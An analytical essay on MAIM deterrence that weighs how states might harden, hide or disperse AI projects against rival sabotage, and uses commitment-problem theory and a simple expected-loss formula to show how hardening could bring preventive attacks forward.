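A government that learns how easily others could sabotage its AI projects can make them harder to hit or find instead of giving them up. If it succeeds, it removes the vulnerability that was supposed to deter it. Rivals who expect this may attack while they still can. MAIM's proponents want states to stay vulnerable and open with one another, so hardening or secrecy would undermine their plan.

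### Ways to stop being a target

In RAND's collection of papers on the AGI race, Karl Mueller describes how a state could make attacks on its AI look unlikely to succeed. It could intercept attacks, hide its facilities or mislead attackers about them, harden those facilities, and keep spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Different kinds of attack require different hardening, since concrete that stops a missile doesn't stop a hacker or a bribed employee.

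These measures can be expensive, and a state pays for most of them before it knows whether anyone would have attacked. Partial protection may achieve little, because attackers can choose whatever weak point remains. Mueller expects American companies to resist giving up efficiency for resilience if they don't see the need. Public talk of bombing data centres might persuade them that the need exists.

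Secrecy takes fewer resources than hardening. In an AI Frontiers article on observability, Jason Ross Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. He thinks this would be a rational way to avoid sabotage, even though it would destabilise MAIM.

A government could also bring AI laboratories under military control, with guards and security clearances. That would make them harder to attack but more alarming to rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A laboratory run by the Pentagon would presumably worry them much more than a company's board-game program.

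### Why rivals can't rely on a promise

A state that protects its project could promise never to use the resulting AI to dominate anyone. Its rivals would have trouble believing this, because nobody could enforce the promise once the state was strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Even repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

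In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if neither state is mistaken about the other. Suppose the United States and China divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. If China's chance of winning today is 0.6, it can expect 48 a year from fighting, or 480 in total. An equal split would give each country 500, which both prefer to war.

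Now suppose that after the first year, American AI will cut China's chance of winning to 0.1. From then on, China can expect only 8 a year from fighting, so the United States can keep the peace by offering it that amount. Even if the United States hands over all 100 in the first year, China gets only 172 over the ten years, which is less than it can expect from fighting at once. An American promise of 50 a year would prevent the war if China believed it, but China has no reason to. Powell writes that the temporarily strong state acts to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance".

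Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do to make such a promise believable. Penalties that would hurt the country today might seem trivial once AI had made it enormously richer and stronger. The promise would also have to hold through changes of president and despite the effects of great power on the people who have it. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that only the United States will get powerful AI.

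Reassuring rivals is easier if they have doubts. Chinese leaders may not be sure that AI can bring decisive power, that the Americans are close to getting it, or that they would use it to threaten China's survival. The United States then only has to reassure them enough that war doesn't seem worth the risk. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. They also point out that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that states can't trust rivals with superintelligence, don't consider that a state might try to earn that trust.

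### How hardening could bring an attack forward

A state thinking about attacking a rival's project has to estimate the chance *a* that the attack would work, the chance *r* that the project would succeed without an attack, the loss *L* the state would suffer if the project succeeded, and the loss *K* it would suffer by attacking. An attack is worthwhile if *a* × *r* × *L* is greater than *K*.

Let *r* be 0.5, *L* 100 and *K* 30. If the data centres are exposed and *a* is 0.8, the attack prevents an expected loss of 40, which is more than *K*, so the state gains by attacking. If hardening has reduced *a* to 0.3, the attack prevents an expected loss of 15, which is less than *K*, so the state does better to leave the project alone. A fully hardened project is therefore safer, but a rival state that expects the hardening to be finished next year may think this year is its last chance to attack.

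The state could also wait for better information. Suppose that in a year it will know whether the project is going to succeed, and will still have time to attack. The table shows its expected gain from each choice, compared with never attacking.

| | Attack now | Wait, and attack only if the project is going to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| *a* stays at 0.8 | 10 | 25 |
| *a* falls to 0.3 next year | 10 | 0 |

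Without hardening, the state should wait, because there is a 50% chance it will learn that it doesn't need to attack. Expected hardening makes waiting worthless, so a state that would otherwise have waited attacks at once, despite a 50% chance that the project would have failed anyway.

If *r* is only 0.2, attacking even an exposed project prevents an expected loss of 16, which doesn't justify a cost of 30. A government that wants to protect its AI should therefore harden the project long before the AI looks decisive. The worst time for advocates of sabotage to publicise how exposed the data centres are is when superintelligence already seems near.

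Hardening in secret avoids giving a rival an obvious deadline for attacking, but defences that nobody knows about don't deter anyone. Fearon describes a similar problem before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders refused to make concessions because they were sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately, but Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. A government that has secretly protected its data centres may likewise suffer an attack that a better-informed enemy wouldn't have attempted.

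The cost of attacking also matters. Mueller warns that if it is low, a state has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. With *K* at 3, attacking the same project would be worthwhile even if *a* were only 0.1. Hardening that would easily discourage a missile strike may therefore fail to discourage hackers, who can keep trying.

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends heavily on *L*. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AI won't let any country conquer or freely coerce a nuclear power whose forces are properly organised. If Chinese leaders agreed and put *L* at 40, attacking wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he recognises that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

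The simple formula may understate the danger of unlikely but large losses. It treats a 50% chance of losing 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as equally good reasons to attack. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), which models the decision in more detail, finds that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Many officials probably see superintelligence as a shift of this kind.

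Even so, China may not be looking for a chance to attack. Mueller thinks it might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and try to put the technology to better use. If so, an attack that slowed American research would also harm China.

### Attacking the wrong project

How well states can see each other's projects may matter as much as how well they protect them. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in becoming much more powerful. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows they would attack before the investment paid off and so doesn't invest. If they might miss it, the state may be tempted to invest in secret and present them with the finished result. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

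This is probably the best formal support for MAIM, because it shows that threatening preventive attack can keep the peace without anyone carrying out the threat. But it works only if states can see what the others are doing, and the threat gives them a reason to hide it. They also can't easily prove that their intentions are peaceful. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* observes that Iran has always called its nuclear programme peaceful, which it would say whether or not that was true. A Chinese company that said it was only building a better chatbot would have the same difficulty.

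The formula also shows how claims that sabotage is easy could lead a state to attack on weaker evidence. If *L* is 100, *K* is 30 and the state puts *a* at 0.4, it needs to think the project is at least 75% likely to succeed before it attacks. If somebody convinces it that *a* is 0.8, the threshold falls to 37.5%. More than six in ten of the projects it attacked at that threshold would have failed without an attack.

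Arnold doubts that the United States and China could know enough about each other's AI work to avoid such mistakes. Spies and satellites can count data centres and chips, but better algorithms can matter just as much and are much harder to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its low cost surprised senior American officials, even though American intelligence had been watching Chinese AI for years. In one of Arnold's examples, the Americans notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

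Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. The espionage needed to track it would create another problem, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it too. Each government might then decide that the other was about to attack and that it had to attack first. He still thinks MAIM could work if governments agreed on better indicators and clearer thresholds.

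If he is right about observability, waiting becomes less attractive even without hardening. In the table, waiting was worth 25 because the state would learn whether it needed to attack. If the state learns nothing from a year of spying, waiting is worth 10, the same as attacking now, and even a small risk of missing the chance to attack makes attacking now the better choice.

### When only missiles are left

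Companies may get much better at keeping hackers out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a leading AI project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. Tighter physical security and better surveillance might also make it very difficult for agents to sabotage the project from inside, leaving missiles as the only option for a rival that still wanted to stop it.

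This could make attacks rarer, since few governments would fire missiles at a nuclear power over a computer project. But it would also remove the milder steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. A government that expected a rival's AI to threaten its survival would have to choose between accepting the threat and risking nuclear war. Hidden projects would make the choice worse by making mistakes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, imagine a state that fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there.

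They accept that this may not happen, because AI will also help attackers and nobody knows which side will benefit more. They also note that even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged their intended targets, so states may have fewer effective alternatives to missiles than MAIM assumes.

### What defenders can answer

Defenders of MAIM can say that these dangers come from the race and not from people who write about it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, give this view some support in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing raises the risk of nuclear escalation, but they think a deterrence regime does too, and they can't say which would be worse.

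This answer is persuasive for *r* and *L*, which depend mainly on what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but less so for *a*. Essays that describe AI projects as easy to sabotage are meant to raise other people's estimates of *a*, and the projects' owners may respond by trying to lower *a*.

Defenders can also point out that large data centres are hard to bury, so hardening them is slow and costly. A rival then has less reason to attack early. Suppose a year of construction lowers *a* only from 0.8 to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 20, twice as much as attacking now, and it remains the better choice unless *a* falls below 0.5. This is a good reply about buildings, but software security and secrecy can change much faster, and they affect the covert sabotage that MAIM's proponents prefer.

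The proponents also advise against hardening and recommend transparency. Mueller treats deliberate vulnerability, an idea he takes from Hendrycks and colleagues, as one way to reassure a rival. But he doubts it would be easy for the United States, which has many AI facilities, most of them privately owned. A government that has just read about plans to bomb its data centres will probably choose protection over vulnerability.

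Inspections raise a similar difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 about banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were needed to check, but inspectors could also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

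Daley expects the same trouble with AI, because access that reassures one side can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit later. He also thinks a leading country would have little incentive to accept monitoring if it expected its lead to bring lasting dominance, which is the situation MAIM was designed for.

### Stability through resilience

Frelinger and Mueller, strategists at RAND, would rather make attacks pointless than rely on the threat of them. Under their strategy, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter any AI-enabled weapons its adversaries acquire. The strategy isn't meant to win the AI race, and it borrows from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

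In the formula, a resilient American industry lowers *a* for anyone thinking of attacking it. Being able to counter a rival's new weapons lowers *L* for the United States, which then has less reason to attack China. If *L* fell from 100 to 50, attacking even an exposed Chinese project would prevent an expected loss of only 20, less than the attack's cost of 30.

Besides resilience, Mazarr wants both countries to pledge not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence and keep investing in AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to panic. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He thinks nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty that it couldn't get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

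Resilience also protects a state that does want to dominate. If China could no longer sabotage American AI, it would have to trust the United States not to exploit a decisive lead, which brings back the commitment problem. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country gets a sudden monopoly. Someone who expects runaway AI research within months will find his plan much less reassuring.

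If a government waited to build resilience until a rival was already frightened, the rival could see a last chance to attack, which is what resilience is meant to prevent. Mueller's near-term advice mostly avoids this problem. He suggests removing the most tempting vulnerabilities and getting better at identifying who is behind an attack, neither of which gives a country much new power to hurt anyone.

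*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's intentions, and it supports a mixed approach. Limited containment short of war gives the rising state less reason to fake friendliness, so its cooperative gestures become more believable. Those gestures can then persuade the declining state not to attack, even when the shift in power is large. This depends on the two states having compatible goals. Restrictions on chip exports might count as limited containment, although China would hardly find them reassuring.

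### Whether anyone has hardened because of it

There is very little evidence that talk of sabotage has led anyone to harden a data centre. Mueller and Mazarr both recommend protecting AI facilities, but neither names a company or government that has done so because of MAIM. If Mazarr was right in early 2026 that neither country was thinking in terms of a sudden strategic defeat, they had little reason to prepare for attacks meant to prevent one.

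American companies have had more ordinary reasons than sabotage to improve their security, and the threat from criminals would be enough to justify much of that work. Arnold wrote in August 2025 that security was still "shockingly lax" even at the largest laboratories, though he saw some signs of improvement. He complained that China had benefited from poorly protected secrets. A company that restricts access to its models to protect its secrets also makes them harder to sabotage, so better cybersecurity alone can't show which threat the company had in mind.

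Dispersal is just as ambiguous. The American AI industry's many sites help to protect it, but competing companies would have built them even without threats. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models also protects those models incidentally, since nobody can destroy a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But publishing reveals progress, which suggests that in 2025 these companies were more interested in attracting users than in avoiding sabotage.

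Protection against missiles would be stronger evidence than security measures that also guard against theft. But Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf give companies a better reason to consider air defence than an American policy paper does. The clearest evidence would be a developer far from any war that protected its site and said it feared preventive sabotage. For example, a company might bury a training cluster in Indiana, or a Chinese ministry might move one into a mountain.

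So far, the response that is easiest to trace to MAIM is Mazarr's proposal to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, which he explicitly presents as an alternative to MAIM. If Washington adopts it, the publication of MAIM will have helped to make American AI harder to sabotage.
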